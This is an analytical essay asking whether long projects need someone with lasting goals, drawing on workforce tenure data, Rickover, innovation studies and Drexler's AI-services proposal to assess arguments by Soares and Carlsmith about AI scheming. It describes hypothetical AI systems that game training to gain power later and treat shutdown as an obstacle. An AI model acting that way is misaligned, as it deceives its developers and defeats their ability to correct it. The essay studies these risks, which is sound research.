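# Human Research Organizations as Evidence on Whether Long-Term Work Needs People With Lasting Goals

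## The question and its terms

Large projects often continue after many of the people who started them have left. Suppose a company spends ten years building a railway tunnel. The surveyors leave once they have fixed the route, the first designers move to other employers, and contractors come and go, so few of the people at the opening were there at the start. The company may still have finished the tunnel because a handful of people wanted it throughout, noticed when the plan was failing and changed it. Or the plan, the contracts and the division of labor may have been enough, without anyone wanting the tunnel for all ten years.

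The disagreement matters to research on AI safety because AI systems may come to do work of this length. In *Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting*, Nate Soares claims that an AI's success at long tasks and its having wants go together, and he calls the first without the second "a contradiction—or at least an extreme surprise". He uses "want" in a behavioral sense, in which a system wants an outcome if it keeps producing that outcome from many starting points and past many obstacles, whatever happens inside it. An AI with lasting wants might have a motive to deceive the people training it, since they could change what it wants. Critics reply that companies and laboratories already do long work through staff who each handle a limited part and soon move on.

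### Horizons, tenure and roles

The two sides can misunderstand each other because the question involves several lengths of time. The *task horizon* of a piece of work is how long it takes from start to result. The *goal horizon* of a person or system is how far into the future it cares about outcomes. *Tenure* is how long a person stays on a project or in a post.

An engineer might join the tunnel project in its third year to design the ventilation, on a contract that gives her a tenure of eighteen months. The project's task horizon is ten years. Neither length determines her goal horizon, which could be almost anything. She may care about nothing past her last invoice, or she may live near the line and want trains running on it when her children are grown, after the project has ended.

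A *persistent goal-holder* is a person or system that pursues a project's end result for as long as the project lasts and redirects the work when plans fail. A *bounded-role contributor* does an assigned part for a limited time and is not responsible for the end result. The ventilation engineer is a bounded-role contributor even if she cares deeply about the railway, because rescuing the project is someone else's job.

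Persistence as a skill is also separate from having lasting goals. *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*, a paper from the 2025 NeurIPS machine-learning conference, treats "persistence", "dexterity" and "adaptability" as abilities that underlie an AI's performance on long tasks, and offers small tests for them. Scores on a simple test of adaptability correlated at 0.95 with scores on SWE-bench, a set of software-repair problems. An AI could do very well on all such tests without caring about anything that happens after the task.

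### How many of the original staff remain

In a simple model of turnover, everyone has the same chance of leaving in any given month, however long they have stayed. If the average stay is m years, the expected share of the founding team still present after t years is e^(−t/m). With an average stay of two years, the expected share left at the end of a ten-year project is e^(−5), or about 0.7 percent. For a founding team of a hundred, there is a roughly even chance that nobody remains by then, and a post that the company always refills at once will have had six holders on average.

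Two years is a somewhat short stay in a job in the United States. Official figures reprinted in EdexLive's *US job openings remain largely unchanged at 7.7 million in October* show 3.3 percent of jobs ending in a month. If people leave at random at that rate, the average stay is about thirty months, and 1.8 percent of a team remains after ten years. Surveys of people currently in work give longer stays. The median worker had been with the same employer for 4.1 years in January 2022 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Employee Tenure in 2022*, 2022) and for 3.9 years in January 2024 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Median tenure with current employer was 3.9 years in January 2024*, 2024). If departures are random, a median of 3.9 years corresponds to an average stay of 5.6 years, which would leave 17 percent of the team after ten years. The sources differ partly because a count of jobs ending includes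 more short jobs, which end often, while a survey of current workers includes more long ones. *Employee Tenure (Still) Averages Four Years* also points out that the surveys measure time with an employer, not time in a role, and a person can leave a project without leaving the firm.

The assumption that people leave at random is the weaker one. Given the 2022 median, it implies that about 18 percent of workers should have ten or more years with their employer, but the actual figure was about a third, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *About one-third of wage and salary workers had 10 or more years* (2022). Real workforces therefore include some people who stay for a long time and others who leave quickly, and those who stay are not a random sample. Managers had a median of 5.7 years with their employer in 2024, against 2 years for people who prepare and serve food. Turnover is not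 new either, since the Employee Benefit Research Institute, a research group in Washington, found that median tenure for workers aged 25 and over has stayed near five years for four decades, and that most workers never had a career with a single employer.

So the original team as a whole can't be what keeps a ten-year project directed at its purpose, but someone with a lasting goal still could be. Seven people out of a thousand are enough if one of them is in charge, and people in charge stay longer than most. Responsibility for pursuing the result may also belong to a post that successive people fill. Turnover statistics cannot distinguish these cases from one in which nobody held the goal.

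### Training, episodes and scheming

An AI might come to have goals in a different way, through training. The AI models at issue are large neural networks whose behavior depends on a great many numerical weights. During training, a program runs the model on tasks, gives the results a score called reward, and adjusts the weights slightly to make high-scoring behavior more likely. Nobody writes goals into the weights by hand, so any goals a model has emerged from these adjustments. Saying that a model "cares" about an outcome means that its behavior aims at that outcome.

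Much of the vocabulary comes from *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith 2023), a report that Joe Carlsmith wrote at the funder Open Philanthropy. Its central unit is the *episode*, the stretch of time whose results training directly pushes a model to care about. An episode extends only as far ahead as a model must look to avoid a penalty. The section *Two concepts of an "episode"* gives the example of a training run that starts on January 1 and finishes on July 1. The episode in that run cannot exceed six months, because no adjustment to the weights could have depended on anything later, and it may be much shorter.

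Engineers also use "episode" loosely for any natural unit, such as a game of chess or a conversation with a user. Carlsmith warns that such a unit may not be an episode in the strict sense, and that one has to look at how the training process works to find out. He imagines an agent that each day can either take 1 point for itself or give 10 points to the next day's agent. If training pushes the agent to give the points away, the real episode is longer than a day, even if engineers call each day an episode. Simple versions of policy gradients, a common training method, teach the agent to take its point. In 2020 experiments that Carlsmith describes, Krueger and colleagues found that another method, Q-learning, sometimes taught cooperation even though it is designed to ignore reward on later days. Two of the five agents in the plots he reprints cooperated almost 90 percent of the time.

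A *beyond-episode goal* is an AI's concern for outcomes that come after the episode has ended. Training can produce one unintentionally. A model that earns reward for collecting gold coins in a ten-minute window might learn to want as many coins as possible in that window, or as many as possible over all time, and both goals could earn the same reward. In *Two sources of beyond-episode goals*, Carlsmith gives reasons for and against expecting the longer goal. Goals do not have time limits by default, so a model that wants a math problem solved may still want that after its five minutes are up. It may also measure time in words produced or simulated steps, which correspond poorly to calendar time. However, training penalizes a beyond-episode goal whenever it reduces reward within the episode. For example, a model will score badly if it spends its five minutes writing a letter urging the world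 to solve the problem within a century.

*Scheming* is performing well in training as a strategy for gaining power later. Carlsmith compares schemers to employees. Some engineers try to make good widgets, and others try to get good performance reviews, perhaps because they like praise or because they want a raise and a nicer house. A schemer resembles the engineer who wants the raise, except that it wants power, for itself or for other AIs. Carlsmith's closest human parallel is a man whose employer has wired his brain to a machine that keeps adjusting it to make him a better widget engineer. The man wants to compose music, so he engineers widgets as well as he can, hoping that the machine will then leave his love of music alone.

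Scheming in this sense requires that a model understand that it is in training, have a beyond-episode goal, and aim at reward because it expects reward to bring power that serves the goal. A model that cares only about the episode has no reason to seek power that arrives after it. Carlsmith put the probability of scheming at about 25 percent, which he calls a gut estimate, for a goal-directed, somewhat better-than-human model that understands it is in training and whose developers used standard methods on varied, long, real-world tasks. Greenblatt (2025), in *How will we update about scheming?*, also arrives at about 25 percent, but for the probability that the first AIs able to replace top human experts will be scheming. Both figures are personal judgments, so their agreement shouldn't count as a measurement.

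Redwood Research's later *Training-time schemers vs behavioral schemers* distinguishes models that reason about gaining power while in training from models that eventually act to gain it, and argues that a model can be either one without being the other. The link between long-term work and scheming discussed below concerns the reasoning in training, since that is where Carlsmith's beyond-episode goals have their effect.

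### Two ways to train for long work

Developers who want an AI to do long work could train it on long episodes. In Carlsmith's example, the model acts, and training adjusts its weights based on the results a calendar month later. This pushes the model to care about what happens within the month but puts no direct pressure on it to care about what happens afterward, so the basic reason to doubt that it will develop beyond-episode goals is the same as for a five-minute episode. Carlsmith still thinks long episodes make such goals somewhat more likely, because a model that has practiced reasoning about distant consequences has more of the skills a schemer needs, though he admits this intuition is hazy.

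Training on long episodes becomes impractical as the work gets longer. To train a model this way to maximize a company's profit over a year, developers would have to let it act for a year, score it, and repeat the cycle many times. The alternative is to use short episodes and reward actions that evaluators think will have good long-term results. If this works, the model comes to care about next year's profit even though no reward ever depended on it, so the developers have deliberately given it a beyond-episode goal. If it fails, the model may learn only to please the evaluators.

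Carlsmith thinks the short-episode method is more dangerous in two ways. First, only the evaluators' judgment limits how far ahead the model learns to look, not the length of the episode. Second, that judgment is noisier than real results. Evaluators may be able to tell that a course of action will make the company successful in three years but not whether it will seriously harm others along the way, so they could instill a worse goal than they intended. He also mentions a third approach, in which developers assemble an agent from trained models and give it a long-term objective without training the whole agent directly on that objective. Such an agent could still behave badly, but it would not be a schemer by his definition.

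### The argument in steps

The worry about long-term work can be stated as a chain of premises. The early ones are based on Soares's claim, and Carlsmith argues for the last.

1. Long, ambitious work needs a persistent goal-holder.
2. This is as true when AI does the work as when people do it.
3. When AI does the work, the AI itself must be the goal-holder; a human supervisor or a written plan cannot fill the role.
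4. AI that is useful for such work will therefore have beyond-episode goals.
5. Beyond-episode goals make scheming more likely.

Premise 4 depends on the project running longer than the episode, which the first three premises do not establish. An AI trained on year-long episodes could pursue a year-long project to its end, changing course whenever a plan failed, without caring about anything that happens afterward. The assumption is reasonable for multi-year work, because few episodes of that length could be run, but weak for work that takes hours or days. Premise 5 is only that the probability is higher, because Carlsmith's other two requirements must also hold.

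Carlsmith himself doubts premise 3 in some cases. He thinks an AI that cared only about approval for its next suggested step could, under a competent supervisor, supply a year-long plan. But he acknowledges several reasons for pessimism, including that people may be unable to check the steps.

Human organizations bear most directly on premise 1. A long, difficult project that succeeded without anyone keeping its end result as a goal throughout would count heavily against the premise. If successful projects regularly had someone who did, and drifted when that person left, premise 1 would gain support. Organizations also bear on premise 3, because a board, an office or a contract can outlast every employee, and we can check whether the goal survived there or in someone's head.

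The comparison with people could fail at Premise 2. The ventilation engineer has a career, a reputation and concerns that extend well beyond her contract, and an AI doing the same eighteen months of work may have nothing similar. The success of a project with short-tenure staff therefore does not show that workers with only short-term goals would have succeeded. Teams of AI agents are better evidence on that point than any company. Premises 4 and 5 concern what training does to a model, so the evidence for them has to come from experiments on models.

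## The case that someone must keep wanting the result

Soares published his argument in November 2023, when AI systems were poor at long work such as novel large-scale engineering and showed little behavior that looked like wanting anything. Some people took the absence of wanting as good news and asked when the researchers who had predicted goal-directed AI would change their minds. Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, replied that being poor at long work and lacking wants were "more-or-less the same fact". He expected AI systems to develop wants as they learned to do long work.

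### Steering back to the same target

Long projects meet obstacles that nobody foresaw. To reach the original target reliably, a worker has to understand each obstacle, find a way past it and turn back toward that target. Soares calls this wanting "in the behaviorist sense". In his example, nobody would say that an ordinary blender wants to blend apples, but people might well start to talk about a blender's goals if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, loaded itself with apples and plugged itself in.

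Wanting in this sense comes in degrees. A chess program wins however its opponent moves, so Soares counts it as wanting checkmate to some extent. One commenter objected that the program will do nothing if the opponent tips over the board. That is true, so any statement about what a system wants has to specify a range of obstacles. The chess program can overcome only legal moves. A tunnel project may face floods, strikes, lawsuits and a change of government, and whoever completes it has to cope with all of them.

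Soares calls his point almost a tautology. If success at a long task means reaching a target despite surprises, and wanting means much the same, then success and wanting go together by definition. But someone could reasonably argue that something else, such as a sufficiently good plan, can replace this kind of steering.

He adds, while admitting that he argues for this even less, that the target need not be the one the trainers had in mind. Early humans wanted good meals, warm nights and admiring friends. Pursuing these tended to produce descendants, so they acted as though they wanted to leave as many descendants as possible. The difference became clear when people invented birth control. An AI might similarly become very good at getting past obstacles while pursuing a mix of things that were only correlated with reward in training. It might then treat its developers' attempts to shut it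 down as another obstacle to get past.

### Why nobody can write the whole plan in advance

If someone could write down at the start what to do in every circumstance, the staff could follow the instructions without caring where they led. Soares had answered this argument in an earlier comment, which another participant quoted in the discussion of his post. He uses the example of a biologist whose next experiment depends on the last result, so a complete plan needs a branch for every possible result and further branches for every result of each follow-up. If each experiment can come out in three ways and the research takes twenty experiments, the biologist will see only twenty results, but the plan has to cover 3^20 sequences of results, or about 3.5 billion.

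The plan would be hard to write even apart from its size, because scientists often respond to a surprising result by rethinking the problem and inventing new concepts. Someone writing the plan in advance would have to do that thinking for billions of results that will never occur. It takes far less work to employ a person who can think about results as they occur, which is why Soares describes reasoners as a way of compressing plans.

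Soares applies the point to "oracle" AI, which only answers questions and takes no actions. If people asked an oracle to plan long, messy work, it could fail to find a plan or run out of memory and time, and so be useless. It could return a plan that includes running a reasoner on the spot. Or it could ask for observations as they come in and recommend one small action at a time, without its users being able to tell why each action is good. In both useful cases, something still responds to events as they happen, and he thinks people would need to make sure it had the right target.

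The argument convincingly shows that a multi-year research program needs someone or something that can interpret results along the way. But interpreting results is different from caring where the program ends up. A company could hire a new consultant every month and ask each one, "What should we do next to finish the tunnel?" Each consultant would have to be clever, but the lasting goal would belong to whoever kept asking. In the same discussion, Ryan Greenblatt starts from this distinction in his example of a short-sighted employee whom a manager keeps redirecting.

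### What "want" has to mean

Paul Christiano, the founder of the Alignment Research Center, made the main objection to Soares in the comments. He considers a system that is good at answering a user who asks which action would produce the most of some outcome X. It may be excellent at finding ways around obstacles to X, but if the user asks about Y instead, it will be just as good at finding ways to get Y. The user decides which outcome the system pursues and can change that outcome by asking a new question.

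By Soares's definition, this system could count as wanting X. But the arguments about AI risk require an AI that also keeps pursuing X after its developers have asked for Y, and that undermines the tests they would use to detect this. Christiano accuses defenders of the post of sleight of hand. He says they show that an AI doing long work must want something, in the sense of adapting to obstacles, and then treat it as an AI that will resist correction. A planning consultant might route a tunnel for one client and help the next client oppose it. She can overcome obstacles as well as anyone, and neither client needs to fear that she will sabotage a change of instructions.

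Christiano does expect more powerful AI systems to be more likely to have wants, because a system that earns high reward in many different situations is likely to want reward or something that regularly goes with it. He thinks this tendency grows with competence in general and has no special connection to long tasks. He also asked for an example of a task that AI could not do before it had wants, and guessed that Soares would still be writing such posts once AI had made research and development ten times faster. Another participant answered with Soares's older proposal to train a model only on data up to 1990, ask it what a superintelligent machine should do, and see whether it comes up with certain ideas that people had later. This seems to test original thought more than long work, so Christiano's request remained largely unmet.

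Daniel Kokotajlo, then a researcher at OpenAI, defended Soares. He agreed that the case for AI risk depends on people being unable to notice and control what an AI wants, but thought this inability should not be part of the definition of wanting. An AI that wanted only what its prompt told it to want would be very safe, he wrote, but it would still want something. He preferred to establish first that success at long tasks goes with wanting, and then argue separately about whether people will be able to see and control the wants. He was worried about that second question, and granted that wants might become harder to read and control as developers relied more on reinforcement learning, which rewards results. Much of his hope for a technical solution lay in ensuring that the reasoning models write before they act accurately records their thinking.

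Kokotajlo's reply makes Soares's claim easier to accept and much less alarming. It allows for an AI that can finish a five-year project, counts as wanting the result throughout, and would drop the project if its users asked it to. Such an AI need not care about anything after its episode ends and would have no reason to scheme. One of the critics answered that, on this reading, it would be better to point to AI agents that already achieve goals and warn about what would happen if their goals conflicted with ours. Kokotajlo said this was almost exactly how he explained the problem himself.

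A reviewer later wrote beneath the post that the link between long tasks and wanting is obvious, but that an AI could also want to act with integrity, as people do, and that this want could take priority over finishing the task when the two conflict.

### Rickover on people who move on

Soares mentions humans only in general terms, as creatures whose lasting wants help them eat well and impress their friends. Some people who have run or studied large projects claim more specifically that an organization needs a particular person to stay committed to the result.

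Admiral Hyman Rickover is probably the best-known example. According to the introduction to his 1982 lecture *Thoughts on Man's Purpose in Life*, he moved to the US Atomic Energy Commission's reactor division in 1949, directed the building of the Navy's nuclear fleet, and retired in January 1982. In *Doing a Job*, a speech at Columbia University, Rickover (1982) said that transients cannot do complex jobs effectively and that managers should make the work rewarding enough for people to stay for many years. He criticized the Defense Department for rotating its officers every few years, because an officer had to leave about when he had begun to learn the job, could blame his problems on his predecessor, and was gone before the results of his own work became evident.

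Rickover also thought that one identifiable person should be responsible for each piece of work. When he took over the electrical section of the Navy's Bureau of Ships, before the Second World War, different men were in charge of design, production, maintenance and money. Mistakes in design showed up in production, and those in production showed up in maintenance. Rickover made one man responsible for all four functions in each area of equipment, so that he "knew exactly at whom to point" when something went wrong.

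He had a great deal of experience and strong opinions, but he was describing his own methods after a famous success, and he offered no comparison with equally determined managers whose projects failed. Some of what he said also suggests that long tenure matters less than it first seems. He told people to act as though they would remain in the job forever, which is advice about goal horizon that people with short tenure can also follow. He insisted on recording important decisions in writing because people leave and take their memories with them. Years later, he could use the records to see which facts had led to a decision. Written records can therefore preserve at least part of what a long-serving employee provides.

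Rickover thought that commitment to a project had limits, and that a good manager had to be able to "kill his own child". He once went to Congress to recommend ending a project because of technical problems, even though Congress had funded it largely on his word.

### Champions

Donald Schon's *Champions for Radical New Inventions* (1963) is about why inventors in companies and military laboratories struggle to get truly new products accepted. According to Smith, in *The Politics of Innovation*, Schon thought that innovation meets resistance because it threatens established skills and ways of working, and that large companies add to this resistance with formal screening committees. He cited some fifteen major innovations in which a committed individual had played a pivotal part, and called this person a champion. A champion promotes the new idea with great conviction, persistence and energy.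 Later writers added that champions risk their position or prestige for the idea.

The champion differs from Soares's obstacle-remover in that many of the champion's obstacles are colleagues. Rickover recalled that getting approval for the first nuclear submarine, the *Nautilus*, was almost as hard as designing and building it. A written plan is not enough for a project like this, because someone has to keep arguing for it after others have said no.

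However, a list of successful innovations that had champions cannot show that champions are necessary. Failed innovations may have had them too, since enthusiasts also push bad ideas, but people tend to write histories of the ideas that worked. Smith also mentions a 1977 survey in which only two thirds of the firms confirmed that they had someone in the role.

### SAPPHO

Researchers at the University of Sussex designed Project SAPPHO to deal with this problem. Its leader, Robertson (1973), wrote in *Information flow and industrial innovation* that the project began in 1968 and that between 60 and 90 percent of new products and processes failed, depending on the industry. Yet Freeman (1971) reported in *Diffusion of Technical Innovation* that earlier researchers had done little or no work on failures and that accounts of successful innovations tended strongly to become myths.

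The team therefore studied innovations in pairs, each made up of two attempts to bring similar technology to the same market, one successful and one not. They usually judged success by market share. They found about fifty pairs in the chemical and scientific-instrument industries and finished studying 29 of them. For each attempt they typically interviewed three to six people, including outsiders such as customers and consultants who could correct the firm's account. They took a checklist of 120 characteristics to the interviews and ended up with 201 measures for each pair.

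Only a few of these measures distinguished the successes from the failures. Nearly all the innovators, successful or not, had organized research and development, formed project teams and taken out patents. Differences in firm size, formal management techniques and incentives had no apparent relation to the outcome. The successful innovators understood their users much better, paid more attention to marketing, did their development work more efficiently and made better use of outside science and technology. The people responsible for the successes were also usually more senior and had greater authority than those responsible for the failures. Freeman thought their power helped them concentrate effort on the necessary scale and bring research and marketing together.

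*SAPPHO updated* (Rothwell, Freeman and colleagues, 1974) extended the study to 43 pairs. For each characteristic, the researchers recorded whether the success scored higher than, lower than or the same as the failure, then combined the results across pairs. The strongest finding now concerned the seniority and authority of the people responsible. *SAPPHO Revisited* (Radosevic and Yoruk, 2012) reports that a Hungarian team used the same technique on twelve pairs in the electronics industry in 1974 and also found that key individuals were crucial.

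SAPPHO is better evidence than a collection of success stories, but it has several weaknesses. The team did not choose the pairs at random. Even if nothing separated the successes from the failures, about ten of the 201 measures would pass the usual 5 percent significance test. The 43 pairs include the original 29, so only 14 were new. Companies may also put senior people in charge of projects that already look promising, and that promise would then explain both the seniority and the success. When Radosevic and Yoruk repeated the exercise with 45 pairs from software and machine-tool firms in Hungary, Poland and Croatia, the clearest differences concerned users and markets. This does little to confirm or refute the finding about authority, because they mainly set out to examine technology, research, dealings with other firms, users and demand.

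Smith cites SAPPHO as systematic evidence for champions. But he also reports that champions are typically middle managers who take on the role informally, while SAPPHO found that seniority and formal authority mattered. That finding fits better with another role Smith describes, the senior manager who protects a project and gets it resources. Having authority also doesn't require lasting commitment, since a director can approve a budget, settle a dispute between two departments and then not think about the project for a year.

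### Who has to hold the goal

People who say that long work needs someone to keep wanting the result may mean any of three things:

- Someone must hold the goal at every stage of the work.
- The same person must hold it from beginning to end.
- The most capable worker must hold it.

Soares's argument supports the claim that someone must hold the goal, but only if "someone" can include an organization. His definition applies to any system that keeps producing an outcome despite obstacles, so a company could want a tunnel in his sense even if none of its employees did. Rickover, by contrast, said that "people, not organizations or management systems, get things done". The human cases can help settle this, since we can ask whether a person, an office or a procedure put a project back on course.

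The claim that the same person must want the result throughout has less support. Soares's argument requires the target to stay the same, and a series of people could each take it over from the last. Rickover provides the main testimony for continuity, but the harms he attributes to rotation are mostly lost knowledge and lost accountability, which good records and clear responsibilities might reduce. SAPPHO measured the rank of the people in charge, which doesn't show how long they stayed. Founders' deaths are a better test, because nobody chose when the goal-holder would leave.

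None of these writers claims that, among people, the most capable worker must be the one who holds the goal. Rickover said that a manager may not be the smartest or most knowledgeable person in the organization, and that subordinates generally know more than he does about their own areas. Smith's account of the Sony Walkman gives an example. Sony's engineers built a portable stereo player that could not record and concluded that it had no commercial potential. Akio Morita, the chairman, was convinced that young people would buy it. He got the project approved in February 1979 and insisted that it be ready for the summer, although the engineers, accountants and marketing staff all had doubts. The head of the tape-recorder division bought parts for the planned 60,000 players but prepared to make only 30,000. The player came out in July, and the first 30,000 had sold out by the end of September.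 The work took months rather than years, and Smith warns that there are many myths about the Walkman. Still, Sony's staff appear to have built the product well for Morita despite their doubts about it.

The argument that AI will scheme depends on the claim that the most capable worker must hold the goal, because it concerns an AI that does the work better than its supervisors. If a supervisor can hold the goal while a more capable worker pursues it, as Morita did, then the AI need not hold it. Soares doubts that this will carry over to advanced AI, because people may not understand the actions it recommends and so may be unable to tell whether those actions serve the goal. Morita didn't have this difficulty, since he took the player home for a weekend and tried it while he played golf.

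## The case that limited roles and a shared plan are enough

Suppose groundwater floods the tunnel in the fourth year and someone has to change the route. The company's rules might be enough. Under them, the problem goes to a geologist, then a designer, then a budget committee, and each applies the standards of the job without needing to want the tunnel finished. Or one manager might want it finished and tell everyone else what to do next, so that the others need not look beyond their current instructions. Or that manager might be the third person in the post and have taken on the goal of finishing the tunnel along with the job.

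People who doubt that long-term work needs a worker with lasting goals appeal to all three possibilities, often without separating them, but each conflicts with a different part of the argument about AI. If rules and roles can keep work directed at a goal, no one needs to hold that goal persistently. If a manager can hold the goal for everyone else, the work still needs someone who holds it, but that can be a human. If a series of people can hold it in turn, the argument is wrong only in claiming that the same person must hold it throughout.

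### Goals as requirements of a job

Herbert Simon gave the classic account of how an organization can have a goal that its members don't share. His 1964 paper *On the Concept of Organizational Goal* argued that an action in an organization seldom serves a single goal. It has to satisfy a set of requirements, and calling one of them "the goal" and the others "constraints" is largely a matter of convenience. The tunnel's ventilation engineer must clear smoke within a certain time, fit her fans into the space above the trains, and stay within limits on power and money. She can do this without asking whether the railway is a good idea.

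Simon used "organizational goal" for the requirements that come with a role, as opposed to the motives of whoever fills it. The engineer's salary may explain why she took the job, but it doesn't determine the size of the fans. He had developed the underlying idea in his 1947 book *Administrative Behavior*. According to Simonsen, who wrote an introduction to the book, Simon thought that decisions are based on factual premises about the organization and its surroundings, and on value premises, which include goals and moral and legal limits. In one of Simon's examples, a park foreman chooses among cutting grass, planting, maintaining roads and cleaning up. His factual premises are his budget, work methods and unit costs, and his value premises are standards of appearance, cleanliness and recreation. Because those standards come from the law and from society, he can serve the public's aims for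 the park whether or not he shares them.

Organizations have several ways of getting such premises into people's decisions. *Herbert Simon's theories of organizations* (2019) lists training, loyalty to the organization, and formal authority, which rests on the power to hire and fire. Simon also emphasized the division of tasks, standard practices, and channels of communication. Loyalty makes it harder to cite him as evidence that nobody needs to care about the result, because a loyal employee cares how the organization fares. He thought that motivating employees to carry out the plan was a crucial part of leadership.

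A set of requirements can handle many surprises. If a fan proves too large, the engineer looks for another that meets the same standards. Requirements are not enough when no option meets them all. If every dry route costs more than the budget allows, someone has to decide whether to spend more, accept some flooding or stop digging, and the requirements don't determine which. A procedure can specify who decides, but that person then needs some view of what the tunnel is for. Simon's paper allows for this, since it also accepts a narrower use of "organizational goal" that covers only the requirements on posts at the top.

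An organization's goals may also change. Richard Cyert and James March, two of Simon's colleagues, argued in 1963 that a firm is a coalition of shareholders, managers, employees and others, each with their own goals. According to *Organizational Goals*, they thought these groups set the firm's targets for production, inventory, sales, market share and profit through continued bargaining. In theories of this type, firms treat even profit as a minimum to reach before they turn to other aims, according to *Administrative behavior, theory of*, an entry in the online reference work TheorizeIt. A firm that works this way might survive for a century yet abandon any particular project whenever the balance of power changes. So the long life of companies is weak evidence that procedures can keep a ten-year tunnel project on course.

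### AI as a set of services

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, proposed a similar arrangement for AI. His *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) describes a large collection of AI services, rather than the single powerful agent pursuing a goal in the argument that worries Soares. Each service would use bounded resources to do a bounded task, such as translating a document or designing a part. One service would develop new services, so the collection could eventually do any task at or beyond human level, guided by concrete human goals.

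One of Drexler's claims is that a system made of rational agents need not behave like a single rational agent. An old example from voting theory shows how this can happen. Three directors have to choose a northern, central or southern route for the tunnel. Their rankings, from best to worst, are:

- north, central, south
- central, south, north
- south, north, central

Each director's preferences are consistent, but a majority prefers north to central, a majority prefers central to south, and a majority prefers south to north, so no ranking of outcomes describes what the board wants. This might reassure someone who fears a system that relentlessly pursues one outcome. But a board like this might also never dig a tunnel, so some of the safety Drexler hopes for could mean getting less done.

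In a later essay, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler explains how he would avoid this by using institutions as a model. In institutions, planning teams propose alternatives, decision-makers choose among them, operating units carry out tasks with fixed scopes and budgets, and monitors look for problems so that people can revise the plan. AI systems could compete to propose and criticize plans, humans with AI advisers would choose among them, and specialized systems could carry out the pieces. He points out that no single person understands everything in such an undertaking and no unified agent controls it, "yet human-built spacecraft reach the Moon".

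The Moon example is better evidence about knowledge than about goals, because a person can want a landing, and keep asking for it, without understanding the engines. Drexler's proposal also keeps people with goals, since it combines Simon's limited roles with humans who choose among the plans and decide what the whole enterprise is for.

Drexler wants to remove any reason for the AI components to seek power. He accepts that a system persistently pursuing an unbounded goal would tend to gather resources and protect itself, since it could always use more resources and could not pursue its goal once switched off. A system that has to finish one assignment on time and within budget does better by using less. He also thinks components with opposing jobs, such as writing plans and finding faults in them, would be unlikely to collude. His 2019 report includes a chapter on the risks of services,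 among them that they could empower bad actors and make it easier to build dangerous agents.

### Ngo's objections

Richard Ngo replied to Drexler's proposal in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019). He agreed that AI services would probably be able to replace people in most cognitively difficult jobs well before anyone built a single AI that was superhuman at nearly everything. But he thought it would be hard to make powerful services safe one by one, or to combine weak ones into something that could compete with a unified agent.

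Part of Ngo's case is that a lot of work doesn't divide neatly. While writing his post, he had to keep in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas, which came from conversations, essays and his general knowledge and changed as he wrote. He couldn't see how one service could understand the ideas and pass them to another that wrote the post. He accepted that an AI could have parts, but doubted that parts whose jobs and connections people had specified, or could even understand, would do as well as parts that training had shaped freely. The word "service" loses its meaning if it also covers parts that people neither specified nor understand, because one could then call each lobe of the brain a service, and the brain would be no safer.

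Ngo also asked what would coordinate the services. A service that assigned work to the others would need a broad understanding of the world, and probably very long training episodes so that it could carry out and monitor complex plans. That begins to look like the system with lasting goals that the proposal was meant to avoid. He guessed that Drexler would build this overseer out of bounded services too, and thought their real disagreement was about how well such an overseer could compete. He also expected companies to remove the humans. If a chief executive can't improve on one AI's strategic advice or on the way another carries it out, the company has no reason to keep them, and someone may then tell the combined system to maximize shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agreed that this would be dangerous and considered it more relevant than other threats.

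Later developments partly support both Drexler and Ngo. Drexler notes that systems with many components have become dominant, as he expected. But the components are often copies of the same general-purpose model with different instructions, which fits Ngo's prediction that training one system in the skills many tasks share would be more efficient than training a separate service for each task.

### A manager who keeps redirecting the work

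In the discussion of *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting*, Greenblatt gives the example of a manager who cares about results in the distant future and employs someone "myopic", who cares only about the near future. She gives him a task, looks at the result and gives him another. The pair can reach a goal years away even though he never thinks about it.

Greenblatt was thinking of the AI agents of the time, which were programs that repeatedly called a language model and gave it the results of its previous actions. People wrote the instructions and the surrounding program, so they understood why the agent kept returning to its task. They could also read its intermediate goals in the reasoning it wrote out. The language model, which nobody understood well, produced good answers but was not the source of the agent's persistence.

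A commenter in the same discussion extended the point to companies, suggesting that corporations commonly achieve long-run goals even though the core components doing the work do not want any long-run goal. The commenter agreed that the components want something, but thought it unclear whether they have to want things far in the future. How far ahead their wants extend seemed to the commenter to matter a lot for danger. The comment gives no examples, so it is a hypothesis about organizations rather than evidence from them. It is also ambiguous, because it would be true both of a company where only the founder looks twenty years ahead and of one where nobody does.

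Greenblatt acknowledged that AI agents could be unsafe and that the language model inside one could have hidden goals. He also said that his argument would fail if most of an agent's ability came from reinforcement learning rather than from imitating people or from a design that people understood. Another participant thought this change very likely, because the gains from reinforcement learning would be large and tempting. Developers have relied on it much more since then, so Greenblatt's condition is harder to meet now.

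The myopic employee's manager also has to foresee every long-term harm that the employee will ignore. If he cares only about Friday's deadline, he will use up the spare parts that the project needs next month unless she forbids it. This may be manageable when she knows the work better than he does, but the debate about AI is mostly about workers who know more than their managers.

### A billion dollars, one step at a time

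Carlsmith gives a hypothetical example of that harder case. Someone wants to make a billion dollars legally and ethically by the end of next year, but has no idea how. An AI can work out a plan, and new steps as circumstances change. But it cares only about the reward the person gives for the step it has just proposed, and it isn't powerful enough to seize control of the reward.

Each time the person asks what to do next, the AI looks for the proposal that will earn the most reward. If she can recognize which steps lead toward a billion dollars, and rewards only those, then proposing such steps is the AI's best strategy. It has to think about next year, because she will mark down a proposal that leaves the business without cash in the spring, but it does so only to earn approval today. Carlsmith agrees that something here is steering the future toward an ambitious target, but he argues that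 the steering serves a short-term aim, so it doesn't give the AI the usual long-term reason to gain power.

The example works only if this person can check these steps more easily than she could invent them. In some fields, checking is plainly easier. A computer can take many years to find the two large prime numbers that produce a given product, but only an instant to multiply them. In business, it depends on the decision. Anyone can see that a signed order for three million dollars is good news, but whether buying a competitor is a good idea depends on events over the next year, and the person has to judge the proposal now. She could wait to see how the purchase turns out before giving the reward, but training on such delayed rewards would lengthen the AI's episode and push it to care about the later result, which the example was supposed to avoid.

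Mistakes in checking also add up. Suppose the AI proposes one step a week, and the person has a 1 percent chance each week of approving a step that ruins the business. If the weeks are independent, the business has a 59 percent chance of surviving the year. If the weekly risk is 5 percent, its chance of surviving falls to 7 percent. These figures apply only to mistakes that she can't reverse. If a bad hire or a failed advertisement becomes obvious within a month, she can ask the AI how to fix it, so she mainly needs to be good at spotting irreversible mistakes.

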